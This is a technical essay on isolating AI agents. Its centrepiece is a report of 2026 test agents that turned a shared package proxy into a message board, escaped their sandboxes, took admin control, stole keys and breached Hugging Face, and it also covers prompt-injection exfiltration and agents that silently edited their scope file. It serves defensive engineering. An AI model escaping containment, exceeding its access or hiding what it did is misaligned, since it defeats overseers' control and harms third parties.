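A network rule can confirm that a request is going to an approved service without confirming whose account it uses there. In a case an outside researcher reported to Anthropic, a malicious file in a user's workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude Cowork, an agent running inside a full virtual machine, followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because Cowork has to contact Anthropic's API to work. The attack did not require escaping the virtual machine or contacting a forbidden address.

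Anthropic fixed this by making the proxy accept an API request only if it carries the session token issued to that virtual machine, so the attacker's key no longer works. Anthropic also now treats each entry on its list of allowed domains as permission to use every function available there, rather than just as a safe destination.

To keep identities separate, the proxy or credential store has to recognise each sandbox and supply only that sandbox's credentials, and the service that receives them has to limit what they can do. If both work, an agent assigned to one customer can't use another customer's account. Cowork keeps its main credentials in the host's keychain and gives the virtual machine a token with narrower permissions, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own login. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes narrowing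 access further by creating a new agent for each task, giving it only the data the task needs, and then ending it.

Identity separation fails if an agent can read someone else's credentials from a file. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an Anthropic employee to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like a routine request. The prompt included an instruction to send the employee's Amazon cloud credentials to an outside server, and Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, Anthropic's model-level defences had nothing unusual to detect. Blocking access to either the credentials file or the outside server would have prevented the transfer.

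### Which boundary addresses which threat

| Threat | Boundary that addresses it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen files | Code isolation, if the operator keeps the files out of the sandbox | Files the agent needs for its task |
| Reading a neighbour's memory | Code isolation | Leaks through a shared processor; neighbours' data in a shared proxy |
| Host takeover | Code isolation | Flaws in the host kernel, hypervisor or device emulator |
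| Sending data out | Network isolation | Uploads to any permitted destination |
| Misuse of a permitted service | Identity separation, in part | Anything the agent's own credentials allow |

Separate microVMs can keep two agents from reading each other's memory. But if the agents share a proxy that decrypts their traffic, an attacker who wants the other agent's prompts can attack the proxy instead of the hypervisor.

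Misuse of a permitted service is the hardest threat in the table to address, because a harmful request can look the same as a useful one. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confinement, which forces every action through a monitor, from authorisation, which decides what the monitor should allow. A hijacked agent is a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has no right to it, and it can do harm without exceeding that authority.

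KAIROS runs the agent in a microVM and puts the monitor outside it. Written rules settle most actions. If the rules can't settle an action, such as adding a script that an untrusted web page recommended, the monitor applies it to a temporary copy and lets the agent continue. A language model or a person then decides with more evidence about what the script does. Monitoring adds about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request.

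On AgentDojo, a set of prompt-injection tests, KAIROS reduced the attack success rate from 47.0 to 2.7 per cent. A stricter version that refused every uncertain action was about equally secure but completed only 42.7 per cent of the harmless tasks, so much of the difficulty is in recognising legitimate work. KAIROS does not guarantee correct authorisation, because an attacker may mislead the model that judges actions. Its tracking of where data came from also relies on the agent not disguising the source.

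### What a sandbox can reach through a permitted service

Even perfect rules about a sandbox's own connections don't limit what an agent can reach through a service it takes over. A package proxy needs access to public registries, so it has network access that the sandbox lacks. An agent that takes over the proxy gets that access too. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) states the general rule that an allowlist gives a workload "the reach of any destination it can take over."

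This indirect access is transitive reach. A sandbox's total reach is its direct destinations plus the reach of every permitted service it could take over. For a sandbox $s$, let $D(s)$ be the systems it can contact directly and $T(s)$ the ones among them that it could take over. Its total reach $R(s)$ is then

$$R(s) = D(s) \cup \bigcup_{v \in T(s)} R(v)$$

where $\cup$ means combining the sets. The reach of each service $v$ follows from the same rule, so one takeover can lead to another.

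Suppose a firewall blocks all traffic between sandboxes A and B and lets each contact only a package proxy P, which can contact the whole internet. Then $R(A)$, the set of systems A can reach, contains only P unless A can take over P, in which case it also contains the internet.

The blast radius also includes B, because B runs the packages that P sends it, even though neither A nor P can open a connection to B. A firewall diagram doesn't show this route because its arrows only show who opens a connection, and an attack can travel back in the reply. The full reach of a service includes every client that acts on its responses.

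| Arrangement | What A can reach if it takes over its proxy |
|---|---|
| One shared proxy, open internet access | The proxy, the internet and B |
| One shared proxy, limited to package registries | The proxy, the registries and B |
| Separate proxies, open internet access | A's proxy and the internet |
| Separate proxies, each limited to registries | A's proxy and the registries |

Restricting the proxy's own connections protects the outside world but does little to protect sandboxes from one another. With 1,000 sandboxes, the firewall permits 1,000 connections, all to the proxy and none between sandboxes. But a takeover of the proxy could open 999,000 routes from one sandbox to another (1,000 × 999, counting each direction separately).

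An agent may not need full control of a shared proxy to reach the internet. If it can trick the proxy into fetching any address it names, it can use the proxy's internet connection, even if it can't alter other clients' packages. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent got out of its sandbox through a package proxy, the only service it had permission to contact.

Deciding what belongs in $T(s)$ is the hard part of applying the rule, because nobody has a complete list of a service's flaws. GitLab recommends treating any internal service that an untrusted workload can contact as if it were exposed to the public internet. It also recommends blocking functions that a package client never needs, such as administration, and limiting the proxy's outgoing connections to the registries it serves. Assuming that an agent could take over every service it contacts would be too strict to be useful, since it would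 mean treating GitHub's own servers as compromised, but the assumption is more reasonable for an internal proxy that its operator wrote or rarely updates. Anthropic reports that the hypervisors and system-call filters in its products have been dependable, but that its own allowlist proxy failed.

### Why the proxy belongs outside, with its own enforcement

If the proxy ran inside the sandbox, code that gained administrator rights there could read the real keys from the proxy's memory, change its rules and delete its logs. Abdollahi and colleagues argue that a supervisor's controls are only as strong as the isolation between the supervisor and the agent. They note that audits after recent incidents found agents that had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs.

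Airlock runs the agent and the supervisor in two separate virtual machines. The processor protects each machine from the other and from the host. The agent's machine has no usable network or storage device, so everything the agent sends or saves passes through the supervisor's machine. Even an agent that takes over its own kernel or colludes with a hostile host cannot change the supervisor's rules or read its keys. On a development board that approximates the intended hardware, file performance and the delay for small messages worsened by less than 15 per cent, while network bandwidth fell by half or more.

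Abdollahi and colleagues exclude misuse of a permitted service from Airlock's guarantees. KAIROS has the opposite limitation, because it evaluates permitted actions but assumes the agent will not break out of its microVM. An operator worried about both misuse and escape would need both kinds of protection.

Anthropic's fix for Cowork runs the proxy that checks the session token inside the virtual machine, rather than outside it as is usual. Anthropic put it there because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other clients. Code with administrator rights in the machine could presumably tamper with the proxy, so the fix protects better against a tricked agent than against hostile software that has taken over the machine.

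Moving the proxy outside the sandbox helps less if both still depend on the same kernel, which is why Infisical recommends a separate host. An attacker who escapes from a container into that kernel can also rewrite the host's firewall rules. Suppose an attacker has a one in 100 chance of breaking code isolation and the same chance of breaking network isolation. The chance of breaking both is one in 10,000 if the two are independent, but one in 100 if a single kernel flaw defeats both.

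After the July incident, OpenAI listed the independence of security controls among the lessons in its technical report. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists workload isolation and network isolation as separate requirements. In it, OpenAI says it designed its network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service would not, by itself, give unauthorised access to the internet or other internal networks. In the example with A, B and P, that would require a control beyond P, such as a firewall on another machine that limits P to the registries.

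Airlock also keeps the identity boundary in place if the network boundary fails. The user's credentials stay on the supervisor's machine, so an agent that found another way onto the network would not have them.

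## How a shared service connected sandboxes meant to be separate: OpenAI's package proxy in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had given each agent its own container, with no direct internet access and no intended way to contact other agents. The agents reached one another and the internet through a package proxy that OpenAI provided so they could install software.

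Most public information about the incident comes from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a separate account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, working from about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which made errors, and they did not set out to confirm OpenAI's report. Their evidence is strongest on how the agents communicated, while the account of how agents took over the proxy comes mainly from OpenAI.

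### One package proxy for many containers

OpenAI's research environment started a separate container for each training or evaluation run and controlled each container's network access separately. Depending on the task, an agent might have a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer. OpenAI had containers fetch packages from internal mirrors, including a self-hosted copy of Artifactory, to reduce direct contact with outside registries and make installation more reliable. Some runs could also read web pages through WebCache, another shared service that applied central rules. In the sealed tests that led to the break-in, the package proxy was the only network path, according to The Hacker News' *JFrog Confirms OpenAI Models Exploited Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

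Many workloads logged in to Artifactory with the same credential. OpenAI lists poor attribution of a model's network actions among the risks its controls were supposed to address, but a shared login can't show which run sent a request.

Artifactory was a package proxy and did not intercept all of the agents' traffic. It did not decrypt their model calls or add keys for outside services, so taking it over exposed less than taking over a decrypting egress proxy would. The lesson about sharing still applies to both kinds of proxy, because every sandbox can reach them and they have network access that the sandboxes lack. However, a package proxy gives agents more places to leave something for each other than a proxy that only forwards traffic, because it keeps a cache that all its clients can read.

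### A message channel between runs

The earliest agent file OpenAI has found in Artifactory dates from 20 April. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from Google Drive documents it couldn't access. Its failed attempt to reach them through Artifactory left a file behind. On 12 May, another agent needed a missing protein database, reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it, and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Starting on 13 May, other agents found such notes and began to reply.

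The agents did this with the credential that OpenAI had given them for installing packages, and none of it required a vulnerability. Even when they left no deliberate messages, they could see signs of one another, because Artifactory doesn't isolate its users' activity. METR describes agents noticing that the cache listed files that other sandboxes had fetched.

The channel grew enormously in July, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer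 worked.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. By METR's count, about 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined it.

The board made each agent's discoveries available to all the others. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them. The next day agents posted a credential taken from Hugging Face's production systems. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, a different model from the one behind most of the attack, later used that credential to read ten protected rows of a dataset. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others.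 METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability, even a long-running one, probably would not have reached.

Messages and attempts to cheat also crowded out the cache's normal contents. The part of the cache that served as the main board held about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it on 20 July, and roughly 1.2 million of them were messages or file fragments. After an initial inspection, METR judged that fewer than 5 per cent of the remaining entries looked like the result of ordinary package installation.

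### A route to the internet

By 26 May agents could reach the internet through Artifactory without taking it over. They used server-side request forgery, which tricks a server into fetching an address the attacker chooses. The firewall let Artifactory's requests through whether an agent was installing a library or visiting a site OpenAI had forbidden.

On 12 June, agents used the same trick to make Artifactory send a request to its own internal interface and return the response.

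On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted its container. OpenAI's outbound controls still blocked its attempt to connect directly to the internet, but they permitted traffic to one service, the Artifactory proxy. The agent got out by sending its requests through that proxy.

The WebCache incident is closer to the case of a general egress proxy. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload used WebCache to create a Hugging Face repository and set up a small proxy application there, which then relayed their requests. They did this with Hugging Face tokens that other people had accidentally published. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July break-in. But the incident suggests that a service intended for reading the web can become a way out of a sandbox if it also lets agents write to a permitted site.

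### Takeover and outage

On 26 June, agents took control of Artifactory. A flaw in how it renewed login tokens let them turn the shared, low-privilege credential into an administrator credential. They created administrator accounts and installed plugins that ran commands inside the service.

OpenAI had an early chance to stop this on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and recognised that its agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

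Late on 4 July, the volume of agent activity made Artifactory unavailable. Nine days after the takeover, responders found the unauthorised account and the plugins while restoring the service. The outage lasted more than a day, until a rebuilt copy came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI does not say how many other workloads lost access to packages. No agent seems to have intended the outage, and the same traffic could probably have caused it without the takeover.

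### What JFrog says about the configuration required

*Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), a statement from Artifactory's manufacturer, JFrog, doesn't establish whether the same attack could work on other companies' standard installations. It says the flaws affected self-hosted installations and that fixes are available, but it names no setting that had to be on or off. ToolsLib (2026) reports that the flaws could allow an escape "when combined under certain configurations", but doesn't name the configurations either. In late July, The Hacker News noted that JFrog had not disclosed which version OpenAI was running or what permissions an attacker needed beforehand.

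JFrog's security advisories describe individual flaws in more detail. On 27 July, JFrog published an advisory on a flaw that closely matches OpenAI's description of the token flaw. JFrog said that users without administrator rights could exploit it in versions before 7.146.27, so an operator who gave untrusted code an ordinary login would have been exposed. In another advisory, from 12 August, JFrog said Artifactory could issue a token for anonymous use even when the operator had disabled anonymous access. Agents at OpenAI obtained year-long anonymous tokens on 9 July, but neither company has said that the agents used this flaw.

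JFrog's list contains 43 advisories published between 27 July and 28 August, compared with eight in all of 2024. Many of these flaws may have been unrelated to the incident, and the increase partly reflects how hard people were looking. But operators were too optimistic if they assumed that an agent had almost no chance of taking over a mature commercial proxy (*r* in the earlier calculation).

### Why the rebuild did not end it

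On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI responded fairly thoroughly to the compromise it had found. It took the old service offline, preserved its storage for investigation, revoked the agents' credentials and told JFrog about the flaw. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. The cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached an outside website at 00:06 on 8 July, just under 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

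| What agents had before the rebuild | What OpenAI changed | What agents did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in files, written with the shared credential | Removed the credential from new workloads | From 8 July, wrote messages in the names of directories |
| Internet access through forged requests | Restricted the types of request agents could make | From 8 July, reached the internet through another flaw |
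| Administrator access through the token flaw | Blocked the token functions involved | On 13 July, took over again through a flaw in package handling |

The message channel survived because it did not depend on the shared credential. A caching proxy stores an entry when a client asks for something new, so even a client meant only to read can create entries that others see. According to METR, the permissions needed to install packages were enough to create the directories that served as messages. JFrog says the incident shows that a leftover upload credential can act as shared memory between agents. This may describe May and June, but it doesn't explain the July board.

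Agents still had a route to the internet because the rebuilt Artifactory had internet access and undiscovered flaws. OpenAI had fixed a known weakness without adding a separate barrier to stop agents if they found another, and the agents found several.

The agents had changed too. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack during the weeks when the message board and the internet route were available. OpenAI later reviewed the training and found that the model had sometimes been rewarded for solving tasks by probing infrastructure it wasn't supposed to touch, and that such probing became more common. Rebuilding the service did not reverse the effects of this training. OpenAI also says that when the tests resumed, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board.

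During the takeover on 13 July, agents copied the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator tokens. As with the key of a proxy's certificate authority, anyone who has this key can keep using it after the original flaw is fixed. On 19 July, agents in another test, running a different internal model, found the stolen key material and code for forging tokens with it. The first agents had left both in a part of the cache that anyone in the environment could read. The second group used them to make themselves administrators.

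On 19 July, agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to break out of an Artifactory container and take control of the machine it ran on. They also read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud secret store, including Artifactory's master keys and credentials for the security monitoring tool. Early on 20 July, responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

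### A substituted image in the common cache

Artifactory also stored container images, the packaged file systems from which new containers start. Beginning on 9 July, agents exploited a flaw to make Artifactory fetch an image from an account they controlled and save it under a trusted image's name. The flaw, which JFrog rates as medium severity, could have let one agent's code run in any container later started from the image saved under that name.

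The agent that substituted the image was trying to get an easier target for its own test. ExploitGym runs the program under attack in a separate container, and if that container had started from the substituted image, the agent could have run any command there. METR saw agents volunteer to crash their own targets to find out whether the substituted image would load, but never saw this succeed. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution worked in the cache but found no evidence that any workload fetched or ran the image.

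As far as anyone knows, this part of the incident caused no harm, but nothing in the cache prevented it. If OpenAI's systems had created or restarted a suitable container after the substitution, they could have fetched the image and run it automatically.

An unrelated break-in a few weeks later shows that the takeover of a shared cache can make every recent download suspect, even if the attacker altered none of them. Help Net Security's *OpenInfra Europe’s JFrog Artifactory instance breached, packages potentially compromised* (2026) reports that attackers gained administrator access to the open-source organisation's Artifactory server on 31 August, through a different flaw that JFrog had disclosed three days earlier. Exploiting that flaw required no login and worked under the default configuration. The organisation discovered the breach on 15 September, when a legitimate user could not get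 in. It had not yet established what the attackers had changed, but it told users to stop using anything they had downloaded since 28 August and treat it as potentially compromised.

### OpenAI's redesign

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and required every workload in the research environment to run in a microVM, at first with no outbound network access. It cut the workloads' access to Artifactory and later removed the service from that environment. It also greatly reduced connections to WebCache.

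The microVM requirement makes it harder for an agent to take over the machine running its sandbox, as agents did on 9 July. It wouldn't have stopped the message board or the forged requests, because neither required an agent to leave its container. Removing Artifactory and denying outbound access addressed those two problems directly.

The permanent design has two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and another in the surrounding cluster. OpenAI says neither a workload nor a compromised supporting service should be able to change its own network boundary. This responds to a failure on 19 July, when agents used stolen credentials to create public load balancers, potentially exposing part of the internal research infrastructure to internet traffic. Under the new rules, high-risk workloads may not access the internet, directly or through another service,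 except through a cached service for specific needs.

That cached service may also be shared, and OpenAI's published plan doesn't describe how it will prevent one run from leaving something there for another to read. OpenAI does say in the plan that it is isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining supporting services.

OpenAI is also expanding automated monitoring of the agents' reasoning and actions. It claims in hindsight that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. An alert alone might not have been enough, since responders examined one on 27 June and let the run continue. The new procedure addresses that problem, as staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

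### An ordinary failure or a new kind of threat

Horatau (2026), a security engineer, argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that this was a familiar failure to keep systems apart. OpenAI put a component with internet access where every agent could reach it and let many agents log in as the same user. He points out that browser makers have long assumed an attacker will eventually get through their sandboxes, and they design the rest of the system to limit the damage. He thinks much of what OpenAI presents as its models' ability resulted from both the models and a badly designed environment.

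OpenAI agrees that least privilege, segmentation and strong authentication remain essential. But it argues in its report that, after the incident, organisations can no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, or that the limits of human attention and coordination will slow it down. Agents can share discoveries and combine small weaknesses that look harmless on their own.

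Horatau better explains how the incident became possible. The message channel needed no special hacking ability, and any competent reviewer who assumed the containers held hostile code would have questioned the shared login and the proxy's internet access. OpenAI's argument is more convincing about what followed the rebuild. Its staff replaced the service, revoked credentials and blocked the known flaw. That would often be a reasonable response to a human intruder, but agents were back on the internet in two days through a flaw nobody had known about. The models' capability made a familiar design error much more damaging and left less time to correct it.

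JFrog concludes that the speed of fixing flaws is now the leading factor in security, and says OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. Fast fixes help, but this incident is weak evidence for putting them first, because a patch closes only reported flaws and the agents kept finding others in the same service. A separate firewall limiting Artifactory to the registries, as in the earlier example, would have made those flaws much less useful for reaching the internet, even before anyone knew of them.

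## Keeping agents apart inside one proxy

Many of OpenAI's test runs used the same login, so the package proxy could not distinguish between agents. A proxy that holds separate credentials for each agent has to identify which agent sent each request, attach one of that agent's credentials, and return the response to the same agent. A mistake in any of these steps can expose one agent's data to another, even if nobody has taken over the proxy.

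### How the proxy identifies the caller

The simplest method is to give each sandbox its own internal network address and have the proxy identify the sandbox by the source address of each connection. To impersonate a neighbour, a hostile agent would have to send from the neighbour's address and receive the replies, because a TCP connection needs an exchange in both directions before any data flows. If the host drops packets with a false source address, this is very hard without taking over the host. On a plain container network, however, a program with administrator rights in one container may be able to claim another's address. Even without an attack, address translation between the sandboxes and the proxy can make them all look like one caller, and reusing an address too quickly may give a new sandbox the permissions of one that has just stopped.

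A second method is a token that the sandbox sends to the proxy with each request. ZenML, which makes software for running machine-learning and agent workflows, gives each run a token that the proxy accepts but the destination does not. Infisical rejects any request without a valid token before doing anything else, and rechecks each active agent's permissions every 60 seconds by default.

To impersonate another agent on the same proxy, a hostile agent only has to steal its token, which the victim's sandbox must be able to read. Infisical points out that a leaked token can't be used to fetch a secret, only to route traffic to services the victim could already reach. This protects the keys, but the thief can still use those services.

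A placeholder token does not necessarily identify a sandbox. In Hermes, according to Nous Research's *Egress proxy internals*, the set-up program creates one placeholder for each provider and keeps it when the operator runs set-up again, so that running sandboxes don't lose access. All sandboxes in an installation share these placeholders, so a hostile sandbox already has the ones its neighbours use. That is reasonable when all the agents work for one person, but it would not keep two customers' agents apart.

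A sandbox with a client certificate can prove that it holds a private key without sending the key, so someone who copied the login from the proxy's log could not reuse it the way they could reuse a token. To impersonate another agent, a neighbour would have to copy the private key from the victim's sandbox or trick the issuer into certifying the wrong agent. Palo Alto Networks' *Why Cryptographically Verifiable SPIFFE Identity is Key to Scaling AI Agents* (2026) recommends short-lived cryptographic identities for agents under SPIFFE, a standard for identifying programs, and these identities can be certificates.

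The proxy can also open a separate listener, with its own address or socket, for each sandbox. A firewall outside the sandboxes lets each one contact only its own listener, so the proxy can identify the caller by which listener receives the connection, and the sandbox holds nothing worth stealing. The production system at V7 described earlier uses both separate listeners and run tokens. If the proxy checks that the two match, a thief needs both the victim's token and a route to the victim's listener.

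| Method | What a hostile neighbour needs | How it can fail without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | The victim's address and a way to receive the replies | Address translation, or reuse of an old address |
| Token | The token | The operator issues one token to many sandboxes |
| Client certificate | The private key, or a certificate issued in error | The operator builds one key into a common sandbox image |
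| Separate listener | A route past the firewall to the victim's listener | The firewall keeps a rule from an earlier sandbox |

### Two agents and one code host

Identifying the caller achieves nothing if the proxy ignores the answer when it chooses a key. Suppose agent A works for one customer and agent B for another, and both customers have private repositories on GitHub. The proxy holds a key for each, $k_A$ and $k_B$, but its designers expected one key per website, so it looks up the key by destination alone:

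$$\text{key} = K[\text{destination}]$$

This table has room for only one GitHub key. If the operator added $k_B$ last, the proxy attaches $k_B$ to every request for GitHub, including those from A. When A requests a file in B's repository, the proxy adds $k_B$ because the destination is permitted, and GitHub returns the file because the key is valid. A never receives the key, and GitHub's log records the request as coming from B's account. The proxy is a confused deputy, using B's authority for A. This causes trouble even if A is not hostile, since an ordinary pull request from A would appear under B's name or fail.

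The proxy can prevent this by looking up the caller and the destination together:

$$\text{key} = K[\text{caller},\ \text{destination}]$$

A's request now gets $k_A$, and GitHub refuses it because $k_A$ has no access to B's repository. If the table has no entry for a caller and destination, the proxy must either send the request without a key or reject it, because falling back to another key for the same site would bring the problem back. Infisical's proxy looks up which services each agent's identity may use in its secret manager, and applies credentials only for those. Permit's *Security*, the documentation for a commercial egress proxy, describes a similar arrangement in which each token has its own rules, each secret works only for certain hosts, and the proxy denies any request that matches no rule.

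The lookup can't keep A and B apart when both are supposed to get the same key. With a globally scoped secret, $K[A, \text{GitHub}]$ and $K[B, \text{GitHub}]$ are equal, so A can read B's repository even though the proxy looks up the correct key. OpenAI's shared package credential had this problem. In Docker, a secret scoped to one sandbox overrides the default global one, but if the operator removes the scoped secret, the sandbox goes back to using the global one. A developer who deletes A's narrow GitHub token to cut A off could therefore give A the developer's own, broader token. In Docker Sandboxes, the damage would usually stay within one developer's accounts. A service with many customers would need a separate key for each customer, or rules on which repositories each caller may name.

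### When the agent chooses the tenant

One agent may also legitimately serve several customers. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a hotel-management system, where a manager's agent may have access to several hotels but be working on only one. The agent uses tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to other software. In the usual design, the agent names a hotel in each request and the server checks that the agent's credential covers that hotel.

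Baig and colleagues argue that this check is sufficient for an ordinary program, because the program's code determines which hotel it will name. A language model chooses the hotel based on everything in its context, including text an attacker may have written. They call such a caller a stochastic deputy. It has more authority than the current request needs, it may choose differently given the same input, and it receives instructions and data through the same channel. The usual remedies for a confused deputy require a program to check whose authority it is using, which a language model can't do reliably. Testing can only put an upper limit on how often the model fails, not rule out failure.

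Their alternative removes the hotel from the tool's interface, so the agent cannot specify one. The server takes the scope from a signed credential and filters every database query by it, below the code of the individual tools. It also filters any tables the query joins, which is easy to forget. In the database they studied, one link between tables connected records from different hotels in 15.72 per cent of rows, usually because a returning guest had first registered at another hotel.

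The experiment compared three versions of the tool in 373 trials with eight model configurations. In the most revealing trials, the user asked for another hotel's figures for a "cross-property comparison". The agent's credential covered that hotel even though it was outside the task.

| Version of the tool | What happened when the user asked for another hotel's figures |
|---|---|
| Agent names the hotel; server checks the credential | Agents tried in 26 of 41 trials and succeeded every time |
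| Agent cannot name a hotel; the session sets it | The tool never accepted a request for another hotel, but agents got around it in 12 of 56 trials |
| Agent names the hotel; a standing instruction forbids others | No agent tried in 33 trials |

The 12 successes against the restricted tool bypassed its interface. The test harness kept the session's hotel in an ordinary file that some agents could edit. Eleven of 13 Gemini agents and one of 13 GPT-5.4-mini agents changed the hotel this way, and none mentioned it in their answer to the user. Seven overwrote the original file and five made a new one. The first detector missed the seven overwrites because it looked only for a new file.

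In the deployed system, the scope comes from a token signed by an identity provider, and an agent can't change it without invalidating the signature. In tests, the server rejected all seven kinds of missing or altered credentials. The researchers suspected that access to a command line led agents to forge their scope, and tested this with Claude. It forged nothing in 15 trials with a command line or in 15 without one. An agent can forge its scope only if it has some way to write the file, but models differ in whether they use that ability.

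Resistance to blatant prompt injections varied just as much. Some injections posed as instructions from the system, and others were hidden in a guest's booking note. With the conventional tool, they obtained another hotel's data in none of 26 trials with Claude, none of 30 with the three GPT-5.6 models, 18 of 36 with GPT-5.4-mini and 27 of 36 with Gemini. Yet Claude complied with all 18 of the ordinary-sounding requests for a comparison. An operator who relied on the model to refuse would therefore have to test it again after every model update, with more than one kind of request.

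In tests by Baig and colleagues, the standing instruction worked every time, though the 95 per cent confidence interval for its failure rate extended to 10 per cent. They tested it only with Claude and the GPT-5.6 models, which had also resisted the injections. Their case for a structural limit doesn't depend on the instruction failing often, because removing the parameter from the interface makes the request impossible to express through the tool, whatever the model generates.

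The paper formally guarantees only that an agent will not read outside its credential's full entitlement, a weaker guarantee than this result suggests. The conventional tool already met it, because the credential covered every hotel whose data leaked. The improvement came from tying each session to one hotel. The design also allows a separate tool for choosing among the permitted hotels, which could let the model choose the hotel again. The study covers only one company's system, which the authors' own organisation runs.

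For a shared proxy, the same reasoning favours taking the caller's identity from a listener or a signed token rather than from a header or file the agent can edit. It also favours limiting the credential to the current customer, even if the agent will work for another in an hour.

### Reused connections and misdirected responses

A proxy that chooses the right key can still return the wrong data. Opening a new connection for every request is slow, so servers keep a pool of open connections and assign each one to the next request that needs it. Anything one tenant leaves on a connection may then reach another tenant.

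In March 2023, ChatGPT showed some users other users' data. OpenAI stored user information in Redis, a fast database often used as a cache, and its servers shared a pool of connections to it. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the answer, the Redis client library returned the connection to the pool with the answer still waiting. The next request on that connection could then receive the previous user's data. Usually the data was of the wrong type and caused an error, but sometimes it looked valid and the server displayed it.

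At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a change that sharply increased the number of cancelled requests. Some users saw titles from another user's chat history, and possibly the first message of a new conversation. The bug may also have exposed names, email addresses, the last four digits of card numbers and other payment-related details of 1.2 per cent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI believes far fewer people's data actually reached someone else, but it gave no count and could not rule out earlier cases. It fixed the library and added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it.

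GitHub's security advisory *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026) describes a more recent flaw, in the official TypeScript software for building MCP servers, that sent responses to the wrong client without any cancelled requests. Clients number their messages from zero, so two clients on the same server can easily use the same number. If the server reused one connection-handling object for both, the second client's entry replaced the first's in the table of pending requests, and the answer to the first client's request went to the second. The mistake resembles the destination-only lookup because the message number did not identify the client. The corrected version stops with an error if a developer tries to reuse the object this way.

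Some connections carry permissions as well as leftover data. In the hotel system, each database connection stores the list of hotels its user may see, so a pooled connection could give that list to the next user. Baig and colleagues avoided this by opening a new connection for every request. They had assumed the delay would be negligible, but each new connection added 638 milliseconds, about 21 times as long as a typical query, partly because they connected through a VPN. They now think a pool that resets the permissions each time would be better, though they haven't built one. If the reset failed, one tenant could read another's data without the audit trail showing it.

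### Caches and logs

A response cache saves time by returning a stored answer when a request is repeated. If it matches requests by web address alone, and A has fetched a private file, B could receive the stored copy without GitHub checking B's access. The cache needs to include the caller or the credential in its key, or store only public responses.

A mistake in a cache of identities can be worse, because it affects everything the caller does afterwards. In *Security Update*, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) describe such a flaw in LiteLLM, their company's model gateway. With one optional login method, LiteLLM cached each caller's identity under the first 20 characters of the caller's token. Tokens signed with the same algorithm begin with the same characters, so an attacker could forge a token that matched another user's cache entry and inherit that user's session. The login method was off by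 default, and LiteLLM now uses a hash of the whole token.

Logs combine tenants' records by design. For example, anyone who reads Hermes's combined log to debug one agent also sees the other agents' requests. Permit records which agent made each request, but it can't assign a failed login to a tenant because it hasn't identified the caller. It counts those failures without logging them for any tenant, so an operator reading one customer's log would not see another tenant's failed attempts to impersonate that customer. Permit's log can also lose entries when it falls behind.

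When an agent uses a stolen credential, the log attributes its requests to the wrong agent. In the hotel experiment, some agents used a session file from a neighbouring trial, and the server recorded their requests under that trial. As a result, one Claude agent that had behaved properly appeared to have leaked data. Baig and colleagues found the false records by their timestamps. A proxy could catch such theft more directly by recording both the token and the listener that received the request, since a mismatch would show that someone was using another agent's token.

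### Process memory and Cloudflare's 2017 leak

If one process handles many tenants' requests, their data lies close together in its memory and can leak from one tenant to another. On 18 February 2017, a researcher on Google's Project Zero security team told Cloudflare that some web pages ended with fragments of other sites' traffic (Cloudflare, 2017). Cloudflare's proxies sit in front of its customers' websites rather than between agents and the internet, but they also handled many customers' decrypted requests in shared memory.

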